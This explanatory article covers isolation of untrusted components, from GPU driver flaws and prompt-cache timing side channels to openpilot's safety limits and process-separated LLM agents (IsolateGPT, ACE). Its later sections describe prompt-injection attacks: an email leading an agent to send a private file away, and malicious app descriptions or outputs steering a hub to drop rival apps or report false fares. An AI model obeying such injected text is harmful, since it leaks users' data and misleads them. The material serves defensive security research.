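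Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025, and NVIDIA announced a fix in July. Wiz had reported another flaw with the same effect in 2024, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) records a time-of-check to time-of-use error in the toolkit that might let an attacker run code with higher privileges. The driver has had serious flaws too. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026) describes one in its kernel component that gave users improper access to GPU resources and might have let them gain further privileges. Wiz advises operators to supplement containers with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine for each customer.

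### What response times reveal

Users of a language-model service can learn about each other's prompts without running any code on its GPUs. The service usually answers many people with one copy of the model. Before writing the first word of an answer, the model must process the whole prompt. For each token, it calculates numbers, called keys and values, that depend on that token and all the tokens before it. The server stores these in a key-value cache. If another prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse the stored numbers for that part, which is called prefix caching. It cannot reuse anything after the first difference, because a changed token affects the numbers for every later one.

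Suppose processing takes 0.2 milliseconds per token. A new prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 200 milliseconds before the first word appears. If the server has already stored the first 800 tokens, the wait is only 40 milliseconds. A user who gets such a fast answer to a prompt they have never sent before can conclude that somebody else sent the same opening text. This is a side channel, which leaks information through an unintended effect, in this case a delay.

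*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with an email to "my manager John Doe" about delaying "Project Phoenix". An attacker can send the same request with different names, see which gets the fastest response, and then guess the project in the same way. With 1,000 likely names and 1,000 likely projects, the attacker needs at most 2,000 guesses instead of a million.

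The attack is harder in practice. Servers often store prompts in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, and a guess has to match a whole block to get a faster response. The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so if the attacker repeats a guess to get a more reliable measurement, a fast response may only mean that the attacker sent it before.

Pennas and colleagues measured the delay before the first word for models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Reusing stored text saved more time with larger models and longer shared openings, and the saving was negligible with the smallest model. Queueing delays hid the saving when many requests arrived at once, and a faster GPU reduced it. An attacker could therefore exploit the timing difference most easily against a large model on a quiet server.

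They also tested how predictable private details are. They took prompts from four public collections, hid the private details and had a small language model fill the gaps. It recovered 23% to 53% of them, depending on the collection. This suggests that an attacker would often not need many guesses, though it doesn't measure how often a timing attack would succeed. *Mirage* (2026) describes earlier attacks that recovered prompts from response times, including PromptPeek, which tries possible continuations.

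### A separate cache for each user

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache. Pennas and colleagues did this by adding a different token to the start of each user's prompts. No two users' prompts then begin the same way, so the server never reuses one user's stored text for another.

Many prompts share harmless text, such as the long instructions that an application puts before every question. With separate caches, the server has to process and store this text again for each user. In one test, where users sent prompts similar to each other's but never repeated their own, the server could no longer reuse anything.

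CacheSolidarity lets users share cached text at first. It records who created each cache entry, flags an entry when somebody else uses it, and restricts its reuse in later requests. Compared with separate caches, it increased reuse by up to 70% and shortened delays by up to 30%. But an attacker whose first guess is correct still gets a fast answer. On average, 3.24% of the test prompts were open to such a guess. A service for doctors or lawyers might reasonably prefer separate caches, even though answers would be slower.

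*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) proposes labeling cache entries with a separate secret value for each user. If the server applies the value only from the point where prompts start to differ, it keeps an estimated 93% of the benefit of caching. This is safe only if the shared text before that point contains nothing private.

The same problem can arise on a user's own computer, where one model may serve several websites and browser features. Chromium advises developers who reuse a large model to keep sessions apart, because there are likely to be side channels that reveal something about earlier inputs. Sessions can still share one copy of the parameters, as long as each has its own cache.

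Separate caches leave other side channels open. *Mirage* mentions attacks that use the lengths of tokens in encrypted traffic, and others that use speculative decoding, which speeds up answers and also affects their timing.

### What each remedy separates

Operators can also separate users, or keep untrusted code away from the driver, at several points along the route to the GPU:

| Remedy | What it separates | What remains shared |
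|---|---|---|
| Clearing memory | One program's data from the next program | The memory chips, the driver and response times |
| Hardware partitions | Each user's portion of the GPU | The driver and some parts of the chip |
| One GPU per user | Users' GPU memory and arithmetic units | The computer, its driver and sometimes links between GPUs |
| A broker process | Untrusted code from the driver | The broker and the GPU behind it |

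NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some server GPUs into partitions with their own memory. The GPUHammer paper notes that this keeps different users' data out of the same memory bank, which blocks the paper's attack on another user's model. But in *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found side channels between partitions of NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU.

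The GH200 counts how often GPU programs use each section of main memory. After 256 uses, the driver moves that section into GPU memory, where access is faster. All partitions share one pool of counters and one driver, so when another user's program keeps the driver busy, the attacker's data takes longer to move. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to identify, with roughly 90% accuracy, which language model another user was running, and to estimate prompt length to within about five tokens on average.

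NVIDIA does not consider this a security issue. It described the leaks as coarse and said that untrusted users do not share NVLink, the connection between its chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require a shared connection. They did not recover any prompt text, so for most users this leak is much less serious than one through a shared prompt cache.

Giving each user a whole GPU removes the shared counters, but it costs more if users leave their GPUs idle, and it may not stop every side channel. *NVBleed* (2025) reports leaks between separate GPUs connected by NVLink, even between virtual machines on Google's cloud. In one test, an attacker could identify which 3D character another user was rendering. A dedicated GPU also does not protect the host computer from code running on the GPU, as GPUBreach showed.

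A GPU broker is the only process that communicates with the driver, and it accepts requests from other processes. How much protection it provides depends on which requests it accepts. If it runs any GPU program it receives, a compromised component can still try to read data left in memory or flip bits. If it accepts only a model number and a grid of pixels, the component cannot submit the programs that those attacks need. But the broker then has to include the model runtime, and a bug in the runtime would give an attacker access to the driver and to every input the broker handles.

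If the photo program's classifier needed a GPU, the program could combine such a broker with a separate decoder that has no access to the GPU. The broker would check the size of each pixel grid before running the classifier on it. An attacker who took over the decoder could then influence the GPU only by choosing pixel values.

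## Outputs that a trusted process acts on

An attacker may only need to choose the pixel values, because the pixels determine the label that the main process acts on. A passport can still end up in the shared album even if every boundary described so far works and each answer arrives as 12 valid bytes.

### Why a model cannot clean its input

Chromium tells developers to assume that an attacker who controls any input to a model also controls all of its output. A program therefore can't use a model to make untrustworthy data safe.

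An ordinary program that removes scripts from web pages can copy out only the elements on an approved list. It never outputs a script, whatever the page contains, because none of its code writes one. A language model given the same task offers no such guarantee, because each token of its output can depend on all the text it received, including the attacker's page, and nothing in the model rules out a script. The trusted process therefore has to treat the model's "cleaned" page as carefully as the original.

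The same applies if the attacker controls only part of the input. Suppose someone puts a sticker on a document before the user photographs it. The sticker's pixels can affect the score for every label.

This is a worst-case assumption. A real attacker may be able to produce only some labels, but developers usually can't prove which labels the attacker can't produce. Testing can't prove it either, because the attacker can try pictures that the testers did not.

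Chromium lets developers either parse the output in a sandboxed process or limit the model to simple types, such as a list of numbers. Both options protect the main process from malformed messages. But an attacker can still choose among the answers that the format allows the classifier to give, such as a list of eight valid scores that ranks "beach" first for an image of a passport.

### Lampson's confinement problem

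Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer's program that calls a service it does not trust. Even if the service can access only the data it receives, it can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad work, short of certifying the service, but noted that the customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none. He called preventing leaks the confinement problem, and wrote the rest of the paper about it.

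In "A Note on the Confinement Problem", Lampson described two ways a service can harm its customer even when it has no unauthorized access. It can leak the data the customer gives it, or it can fail to perform as advertised. He worked on the first problem and set the second aside, noting that incorrect outputs at least leave the customer with evidence. In the photo program, the main process is the customer and the classifier is the service. Sandboxing the classifier mostly addresses leaks and leaves the problem of wrong labels, and the evidence of a wrong label comes too late if relatives have already seen the photo of the passport.

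Lampson sorted the ways to leak data into three groups:

- storage channels, such as files and messages that the service writes and another program reads
- legitimate channels, which the service has to use for its work, such as the bill it sends
- covert channels, which nobody meant to carry data, such as the service's effect on the speed of the computer

Storage can be hard to recognise, and even whether a file is open can store a bit. On some systems, a program cannot open a file for writing while another has it open for reading. A service that may only read files can send a bit by holding a file open or closing it, while the service's owner keeps trying to open the same file for writing. With two more files to signal when a bit is ready and when the owner has read it, the service can send any amount of data. Lampson proposed that the operating system copy the file when another program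 tries to write to it, so that neither program can detect the other.

Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data, so the simplest further rule would forbid a confined program to call any other program. Lampson instead allowed calls to programs that are trusted or also confined.

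For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller decides what goes into the channel. The caller can work out the bill from published prices, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees. The operating system can enforce a fixed running time by slowing the service down. According to course slides from Purdue University, a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner concluded that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing covert channels would slow them down too much.

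Masking does not work for the classifier's label, because the main process cannot work out the label in advance. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* describes legitimate channels as "declared outputs", and the label is the photo program's most important one.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer precisely defined complete separation, which they called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One program does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first program's actions would not change what the second can observe.

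Let *w* be a sequence of actions by both halves of the photo program, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the classifier's actions. If view(*w*) is what the main process sees after the sequence *w*, noninterference requires that, for every possible sequence,

view(*w*) = view(purge(*w*))

A single photo is enough to break this condition:

1. The main process sends photo 7.
2. The classifier answers "beach".
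3. The main process reads the socket.

The main process reads "beach" from the socket when all three actions occur, but the socket is empty when step 2 is removed. The classifier therefore interferes with the main process. The condition would hold only if the main process ignored every answer, and then it would not need a classifier.

Noninterference remains a reasonable goal between the classifier and programs that have no use for its labels, such as a password manager. It fails between the classifier and the shared album, even though the classifier has no network access, because what the main process uploads depends on the label.

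John Rushby developed a weaker guarantee that programs of this kind can meet. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), he proposed the separation kernel, a small kernel that makes the programs on one computer behave as if each had its own machine, connected to the others only by known wires. To check the design, one proves that cutting those wires would leave no connection between the programs. In 1992 he extended noninterference to chains such as the one from the classifier through the main process to the album. His version deletes a classifier action only if its effects could not have reached the album through the main process.

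In the photo program, process isolation guarantees that the classifier can influence the main process only through its messages on the socket, including when it sends them. It can influence anything else only through what the main process does in response. This guarantee assumes that the trusted computing base works correctly, and it excludes timing and other leaks through shared hardware.

This guarantee holds whether or not the messages are true. The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007 and stopped certifying products against them in 2011. It noted that meeting the requirements did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system would protect its information.

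### How much an output can carry

The format of a message limits how much data a compromised component can send in it. A message with *N* possible values can carry at most log₂ *N* bits:

| Output | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One of 8 labels | 3 bits |
| One of 40 labels, with a 32-bit score between 0 and 1 | about 35 bits |
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 3,100 bits |
| 1,024 numbers of 32 bits each | 32,768 bits |

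The last row could be an image embedding, a list of numbers that describes a picture so that a program can search for similar ones. It is 4 KB, enough to hold nearly 700 words of plain text. Nobody reading the numbers would notice if they encoded a message instead of describing a picture.

In the 40-label message, the score carries about 30 of the 35 bits, because a 32-bit format has roughly a billion values between 0 and 1. The main process could accept only whole percentages, probably without losing anything useful, and this would limit the score to less than 7 bits and the whole message to about 12.

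A leak also requires the data to get from the main process to the attacker. Suppose a compromised classifier has seen a passport with a nine-digit number, which takes 30 bits to encode. The attacker sends the user 30 harmless pictures and can view the shared album. The classifier labels each picture "beach" for a 1 or "document" for a 0, and the attacker works out the number by checking which pictures appear in the album. Although the label can have 40 values, only one bit per picture gets out, because the main process either uploads the picture or doesn't.

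This attack works only if the classifier keeps information about the passport after processing it. If the program starts a new classifier process for each photo, and the classifier saves nothing to disk, the classifier meets Lampson's requirement that a confined program be memoryless. The attacker's pictures then go to a process that has no data from the passport.

### One bit can approve a payment

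Suppose a company uses a learned component to check scanned invoices. The component answers "pay" or "hold", and a trusted process makes the payment. The answer carries one bit, so it is almost useless for stealing data. But if someone sends a false invoice for €40,000 with pixels altered to make the component answer "pay", the trusted process will pay it.

A component that drafts a 200-token reply to a supplier has about 3,100 times the capacity, but if an employee reads the draft before sending it, a bad draft may waste only a minute of the employee's time. Capacity therefore limits how much an output can leak, but not how much damage it can do. The damage depends on the most harmful action that any valid answer can trigger and how often that action can be triggered.

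The company can limit the damage by restricting payments. If the trusted process makes at most ten automatic payments a day, each of no more than €200, false invoices can cost the company at most €2,000 a day. The €200 limit is a range check, which restricts each value separately. The daily limit is a rate check, which restricts how quickly values can change or actions can follow one another. Neither check identifies false invoices, and an attacker who stays within both limits could still take €60,000 in 30 days.

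### The confused deputy

The false invoice turns the payment process into a confused deputy. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so it had permission to write there. The same folder held the customers' billing file. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills.

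The compiler was using rights from two sources. It used its own rights to write the statistics, and it should have used only the user's to write the debugging output. A file name does not indicate which rights apply. Hardy's remedy was to pass a capability instead of a name. A capability identifies the file and carries the right to use it, much as an open handle does. The user could not have supplied one for the billing file.

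In the photo program, the scam letter with altered pixels works the same way, because the main process can post to the relatives' album and the scammer can't. A label carries no rights, so passing a handle with it would not help. But the main process can record where each picture came from and never automatically share pictures from strangers, so that no label would give the scammer access to the album.

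This rule does not protect the user's own passport, because the user has the right to share it and the classifier has made a mistake. The confused deputy problem is harder to contain when a language model can choose among many actions, as in agents that call tools.

### Simplex: a simple controller as a backup

If a program cannot test whether an answer is correct, it may still be able to test whether acting on it is safe. Lui Sha described a way to do this in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture has three parts:

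- a complex controller, which performs well but may contain errors
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers can verify
- decision logic, which switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover

Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controls were new, and a secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747.

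For example, suppose a car is approaching an obstacle and its simple controller only brakes, at 6 m/s². From a speed *v*, the car needs *v*² ÷ 12 metres to stop, or 33.3 metres at 20 m/s. The decision logic checks ten times a second and assumes that the complex controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before the next check. In that tenth of a second, the car would travel 2 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, from which it would need 34 metres to stop. The decision logic therefore has to switch to braking while the obstacle is at least 36 metres away.

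The calculation works however the complex controller chooses its commands, so that controller can be a neural network. But it needs correct values for the speed, the brakes and the distance. If the distance comes from the same network, an error that hides the obstacle also prevents the switch. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, documentation from 2019–2020, describes a similar check. Given a desired steering angle and acceleration, it tests whether the car would stay safe if it and every obstacle on a list carried out a safety procedure. An obstacle missing from the list has no effect on the result.

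Checking a perception result itself is much harder. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Developers train a network on examples partly for this reason, but the examples cover only some of the possible inputs. Salay and Czarnecki found that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, still apply. This is the case even if engineers can interpret the software's inner workings, which they usually can't with a neural network.

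The photo program can fall back on keeping a picture private, but it has the same difficulty in telling when the classifier is wrong.

### How openpilot limits a driving model

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system made by the company comma.ai. It steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. According to the project page *openpilot*, it works in more than 300 car models, though comma.ai still labels it alpha-quality software for research.

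A steering command passes through several separate programs:

1. A camera process makes images available to the other processes.
2. The model process runs the driving network, which predicts how the car should move.
3. A control process turns the prediction into commands for the particular car.
4. The panda, a microcontroller between openpilot's main computer and the car, checks each command and sends or blocks it.
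5. The car's own steering and braking computers carry out the command, within limits set by the manufacturer.

The first three run as processes on one computer, so they depend on the same kernel. The panda runs its own firmware on a different chip, and a crash in the model process does not stop its checks.

comma.ai's current *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take over immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

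To meet the first requirement, the firmware keeps a variable called `controls_allowed`. The undated *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, written for older hardware, explains that turning on cruise control sets the variable, and braking or cancelling clears it. While the variable is cleared, the panda blocks commands that would control the car. According to *opendbc*, the documentation for openpilot's car-interface software, the panda also starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until software selects a mode for the car.

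Meeting the second requirement takes range and rate checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering commands can range from −100 to 100 and change by at most 10 between messages. If the last command was 20, the panda passes 30 and blocks 60. A faulty network can still reach 60, but it takes four messages.

These checks are much simpler than what they restrict. In *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai calls them "threshold comparisons" and says they therefore need testing only around the thresholds. The tests must run every line of the safety code. The developers also insert small errors to see whether the tests catch them, and a new tool cut the time for this from 45 minutes to 30 seconds.

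The same release includes a driving network trained entirely in a simulator, which is itself a neural network that generates driving video. The simulator has 2 billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of recorded driving. No comparable set of tests could cover everything the driving network might do.

comma.ai has also been removing hand-written code between the network and the commands. Earlier versions predicted where a human driver would go and used a conventional optimizer to plan a path there. With *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai finished removing the optimizer for steering, as well as for speed in one of two driving modes, and the network now plans the path itself. This leaves less conventional code to catch a strange prediction before it reaches the panda.

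### Misbehaving and compromised driving models

The panda applies the same limits whether a bad command comes from a network that misread the road or from an attacker's code in the model process. This is an advantage over a sandbox, which can only contain the attacker's code. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else on the main computer, so users can freely modify all of it except driver monitoring.

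An attentive driver is one of the principles of comma.ai's safety model, and openpilot checks the driver's attention with a second neural network on the main computer. An attacker who took over that computer could presumably turn off the attention warnings. The panda's limits would still apply, but the driver might not be ready to correct the car.

The protection also depends on who can change the firmware. comma.ai disables some of the less restrictive modes in its released firmware, but owners can build and install their own version. If an attacker on the main computer could do the same, they could remove the limits. comma.ai developed the limits by analysing hazards and failures, and its safety documentation describes them as protection against malfunctions, not intruders.

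Modified versions of openpilot are common, so comma.ai adds rules for their developers. Its *Safety* page forbids weakening driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering and acceleration. Anyone who changes the safety code has to keep the full set of tests and can't use the openpilot name. comma.ai bans violators from its servers, but their modified software can still drive a car.

### Two metres in two seconds

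A command can stay within the limits and still be dangerous. Suppose a car is driving straight and the checks permit a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². If the network keeps commanding that value, the car moves sideways by ½*t*² metres in *t* seconds, which is 0.5 metres after one second, 2 after two and 4.5 after three.

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.85 metres on each side. It would reach the line after 1.3 seconds and be more than a metre over it after two seconds.

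The rate check hardly helps, because the command changes only at the start. *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, a reference page on measures of driving risk, gives a limit of 0.5 g per second on changes in sideways acceleration and attributes it to UN Regulation 79. At that rate, a car needs 0.2 seconds to reach 1 m/s², and after two seconds it has moved 1.8 metres sideways instead of 2.

A lower limit would give the driver more time, but the car needs sideways acceleration to follow bends. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 900 metres requires 1 m/s². With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the car would move 1 metre sideways in two seconds on a straight road, but at 30 m/s it could not follow a bend tighter than 1,800 metres. The same command can be correct in the bend and wrong on the straight road, and a threshold check gives the same result for both.

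openpilot's actual limits are looser than in this example. According to the *Safety* page, which follows the standards ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, a car at maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways. If the acceleration were constant, it would be about 2.5 m/s². The limits are there to give the driver time to react, not to keep the car in its lane. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), which is ISO 11270, likewise covers systems that do not prevent lane departures and leave responsibility with the driver.

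The driver is therefore openpilot's equivalent of the simple controller in Simplex. comma.ai wrote in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that, for this kind of system, "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is true only if the driver is paying attention. If openpilot stops steering in the 900-metre bend and the car goes straight on, the car is about 2 metres off course after two seconds, as far as if openpilot had steered wrongly on a straight road.

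### Checks that use other information

A checker needs to know where the lane is to catch a steady drift out of it. Voros, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a steering filter for this purpose on a full-size car. When a driver on a test track deliberately tried to leave the lane, the filter changed the steering just enough to prevent it, without sudden jumps in sideways acceleration. The driver kept control during normal driving within the lane. The researchers left it to other software to judge whether a driver means to leave the lane.

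A filter of this kind could also correct a driving model, but only if the filter has a reliable lane position. If the filter and the model get that position from the same camera and network, one misleading road marking can cause errors in both. A separate sensor or a map would make a shared error less likely, though either can also fail.

The obvious counterpart for the photo program is a second classifier from another developer, with the main process uploading a picture only if both classify it as a non-document. If each misses 2% of documents and their errors are unrelated, both will miss 0.04% of documents. But some documents, such as a creased passport page, are difficult for any classifier. If the second classifier misses half the documents that the first one misses, both will miss 1%. An attacker can also alter a picture until both misclassify it, so under Chromium's rule the second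 classifier adds no protection that developers can rely on.

A person can judge the picture independently. Chromium advises developers to tell users when they are looking at a model's output and where its inputs came from, and to let them review generated text before the browser submits it to anyone else. The photo program could similarly hold all new pictures for a day, then show them together on one screen and let the user remove any that should stay private before it uploads the rest. If it asked about each picture separately, the user might soon approve them without looking. The review works best if the pictures are large enough to read, since the user might also mistake a small preview of a passport page for a beach.

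## Language-model agents divided into separate processes

The photo program can use a label only to decide whether to upload the picture or keep it private. A program built around a language model often has many more options. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is ordinary code that the model can call, for example to search a mailbox, read a file or make a payment.

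Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the annual report to a colleague. The assistant has a mail tool and a cloud-drive tool, each in a sandboxed process of its own. Its main process, which is also ordinary code, runs the loop:

1. It puts together a text from the user's request, earlier messages and a description of each tool.
2. It sends this text to the model, which answers with a tool call, consisting of a tool's name and some arguments.
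3. It passes the call to the tool's process and waits for the result.
4. It adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again.
5. It repeats this until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches its limit.

The growing text is the model's context.

### A context that all the tools share

Page tables stop the mail tool from reading the drive tool's memory. But step 4 puts both tools' results into the same context, and everything the model outputs can depend on all of it. The model may follow text in a stranger's email as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. It might then call the drive tool to fetch a private file and the mail tool to send it away.

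The sandboxes would allow all of this, because the mail tool is supposed to send mail and the drive tool to open files. The stranger influenced the drive tool's input through the mail tool's output, which had entered the context.

The model's context resembles shared memory that every tool can write to. Copying values before checking them prevents another process from changing them after the check, but it doesn't make the context safe, because the model can interpret a sentence in a harmful way even if the sentence never changes.

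A tool may influence the model without running. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that models often read tools' descriptions before using any of them, so a description can affect which tool the model picks. They argue that descriptions and outputs should be "constrained interfaces rather than hidden control channels".

### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

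*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gave each app its own context as well as its own process. An app in this system is a description in ordinary language, usually with the address of an online service that carries out the app's tasks.

The trusted process, called the hub, contains a language model that plans which apps to use, a memory of past conversations, and an operator, which is ordinary code that passes messages. Each app runs in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own operator, memory and model instance. In the tests, every instance used OpenAI's GPT-4 over the internet, so the design separated the text that each instance received but not the computers that ran the model.

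A system-call filter lets each spoke do little more than read and write the handles it needs. Other limits cover processor time, memory and file size, and an app can contact only its own internet domain. The request to email the annual report would go through these steps:

1. The hub's planner selects the mail app and notes that the drive app may have to help.
2. The hub starts the mail spoke and gives it the request. If the spoke needs personal data from the hub's memory, the user has to agree.
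3. The mail spoke's model works out that it needs a file. Its operator asks the hub for that function without naming an app.
4. With the user's consent, the hub returns a format for the request and another for the answer. It adds a temporary identifier in place of the drive app's name.
5. The mail spoke fills in the request. The hub passes it to the drive spoke if the user agrees.
6. The drive spoke checks the format, fetches the file and answers. The hub asks the user again before passing the answer on.
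7. The mail spoke prepares the email, and the user approves it before it goes out.

The operators drop any message in the wrong format. This works well for dates, whole numbers and web addresses, which code can check. Free text can still contain instructions, and Wu and colleagues know of no reliable way to detect them, so their system asks the user to review free-text messages. To help the user, the hub compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran and adds a warning if the plan did not include that exchange.

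Frequent permission requests would soon tire users, so IsolateGPT lets them grant permission for one use, for a session, or permanently. They cannot grant permanent permission for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or buying something.

Some apps don't need each other's data. If a user wants to compare fares from two ride services, the hub keeps the two apps apart and starts an extra spoke with a model but no app. That spoke collects both fares and compares them.

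### Comparison with an undivided assistant

To test the design, Wu and colleagues built VanillaGPT, an assistant with the same features but one shared context. They ran 1,598 attacks on both systems, most of them from InjecAgent, a public collection of prompt-injection tests. Against VanillaGPT, 20.2% succeeded. Many of the others failed because GPT-4 recognised the injected instruction and ignored it.

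With IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks, or about 120, reached a permission request, and every request carried a warning. These attacks could succeed only if the user approved anyway, so at most 7.6% could have succeeded in this test. The evaluation assumes that users refuse when they see a warning, which real users may not always do.

Two further tests involved no attacker. In one, a user told a medical app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. The flight app's description vaguely requested personal information, and VanillaGPT passed on the medical details. IsolateGPT asked the user first. In the other, a fiction-writing app instructed the model to be imaginative, and a symptom app instructed it to be factual. When the user complained of fatigue and pain, VanillaGPT mixed a diagnosis with a story, while IsolateGPT used only the symptom app.

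The division did not make the assistant less accurate. Both systems got the same scores on benchmark tasks that used apps. IsolateGPT was slower, though by less than 30% for 75.73% of the 103 test queries. The averages show which queries slowed down most:

| Type of query | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
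| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Planning and retrieving data from memory, which both involve a language model, accounted for nearly all of the extra time for queries with several apps. Running the apps themselves took a few thousandths of a second. In FreePart, by contrast, copying data between processes was the main source of overhead. Wu and colleagues started every spoke from scratch for each query and expect reused spokes to be faster. However, their tests granted permissions automatically, so the times exclude how long a person takes to read and answer a request. From a sample of a tenth of the queries, they estimated a 1.85-times increase in model fees.

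### What IsolateGPT leaves to trust

IsolateGPT treats the model and the computer that hosts the system as trustworthy. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, although the model may follow a malicious instruction. The apps and the content they process may be hostile.

Attacks that stay within one app are out of scope. If a malicious email takes control of the mail spoke's model, the design aims to stop the attack from spreading to the drive app, but the attacker may still be able to use everything in the mail spoke, which can include years of private correspondence.

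The hub also depends on honest app descriptions, because its planner reads them. Wu and colleagues assume that somebody reviews what an app offers before it enters the app store. But they also want to protect users whom an attacker tricks into installing an app from elsewhere, and that app's description may not have been reviewed.

### How apps influenced the hub

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) showed that a malicious app could influence IsolateGPT's hub without breaking out of its spoke. They used two ride apps, one of them malicious, and asked the system for fares.

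| What carried the influence | Which model read it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The app's description | The hub's planner | The planner left the rival app out |
| The app's output | The hub's execution manager | The system stopped before running the rival app and reported a technical problem |
| The app's output | The hub's execution manager | The user saw an inflated fare for the rival app |

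The execution manager is a language model that reads each result and chooses the next app. Wu and colleagues instead describe a hub operator that contains no language model and an empty spoke that compares the fares. In both accounts, some model has to read the results of both apps, so its context contains both sets of results.

A fixed message format does not prevent this if a field can hold free text, because the text has the right type and the model still reads it. Li and colleagues show one example of each attack and don't report how often such attacks work.

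None of the three attacks read another app's memory or files. IsolateGPT's processes still separated the apps' code, stored data and network access, and an app needed permission to get data from another app. Li and colleagues describe its protection of private data as "user-guided" and accept that its planning is sound if the descriptions are honest. The design therefore remains useful against an app that tries to take data directly and against the accidental sharing in the medical example, but it does not ensure that the hub chooses apps fairly or reports their results correctly.

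### Planning before reading untrusted text

Li and colleagues' own system, ACE, makes a plan before any model reads text from an app. Its name stands for its three phases, Abstract, Concrete and Execute.

In the abstract phase, a language model receives the user's request but no information about the installed apps. It defines hypothetical apps for the task, such as one that loads a document and another that summarises text, and then writes a short program that uses them. The program can contain conditions and loops, but ACE restricts it to a subset of Python so that other code can analyse it.

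In the concrete phase, ACE looks for installed apps that match the invented ones. A second model compares one invented app with one installed app at a time. If their inputs or outputs differ, it writes code to convert between them. Instructions in one app's description can't make this model reject a competing app, because the competing app is not in the same context. If several plans would work, ACE prefers one whose apps need fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network.

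In the execution phase, a trusted process called the orchestrator runs the program and each app in separate containers. The apps can exchange data only through the orchestrator, which checks the data's type. ACE never gives an app's output to the planning models, so text in an email cannot add a step to the plan.

A malicious app might still be selected because of a false description, since the matching model has to read each app's description. Apps can also still return false outputs. A ride app can deliberately misstate its fare, and an app that uses a language model to summarise documents can produce a misleading summary of a hostile one.

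### Checking where data can go

ACE also checks the plan for leaks before it runs. In a simple version of this check, each piece of data has a set of labels, such as {financial} or {personal}, and each app has a set of labels for the data it may receive. Suppose the plan calls app *f* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and stores the answer in *y*. If L stands for a set of labels, ACE allows the call only if

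L(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*x*ₙ) ⊆ L(*f*)

The app must be allowed to receive every kind of data in its inputs. ACE then sets L(*y*) = L(*f*), because the app's answer could contain any data the app is allowed to receive.

For example, a plan might load bank details, labelled {financial}, and pass them to a mail app that may receive only {personal} data. ACE rejects the plan, whether the mistake came from the planning model or from the user's request.

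ACE repeats its analysis of a loop until the labels stop changing, because a single pass can miss a leak. For example, if a loop sends a variable over the network and then fills that variable with bank details, it does not send the bank details until its second round.

A plan can also leak data without copying it. If the plan stores "0" when a secret begins with 0 and "1" otherwise, the stored value reveals whether the secret begins with 0. ACE handles this by giving each value the labels of any condition that determined it.

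The check depends on users correctly labeling their requests and other data sources, and ACE won't detect a leak from a source they forgot to label. Li and colleagues also exclude side channels and container escapes.

### ACE's results and its cost in usefulness

Li and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 InjecAgent cases, and it never ran an attacker's app. It also stopped the three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT. The result did not depend on which language models they used, as expected, since ACE keeps apps' outputs away from the planning models.

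Usefulness varied much more. With the best combination of models, ACE chose the right apps in 82.1% of cases and ran 91.7% of those plans without errors, for an overall success rate of 75.2%. When one model did both kinds of planning, overall success ranged from 47.2% to 67.8%. Li and colleagues give no score for the same tasks without ACE's restrictions, so it is unclear how many of the failures the security design caused.

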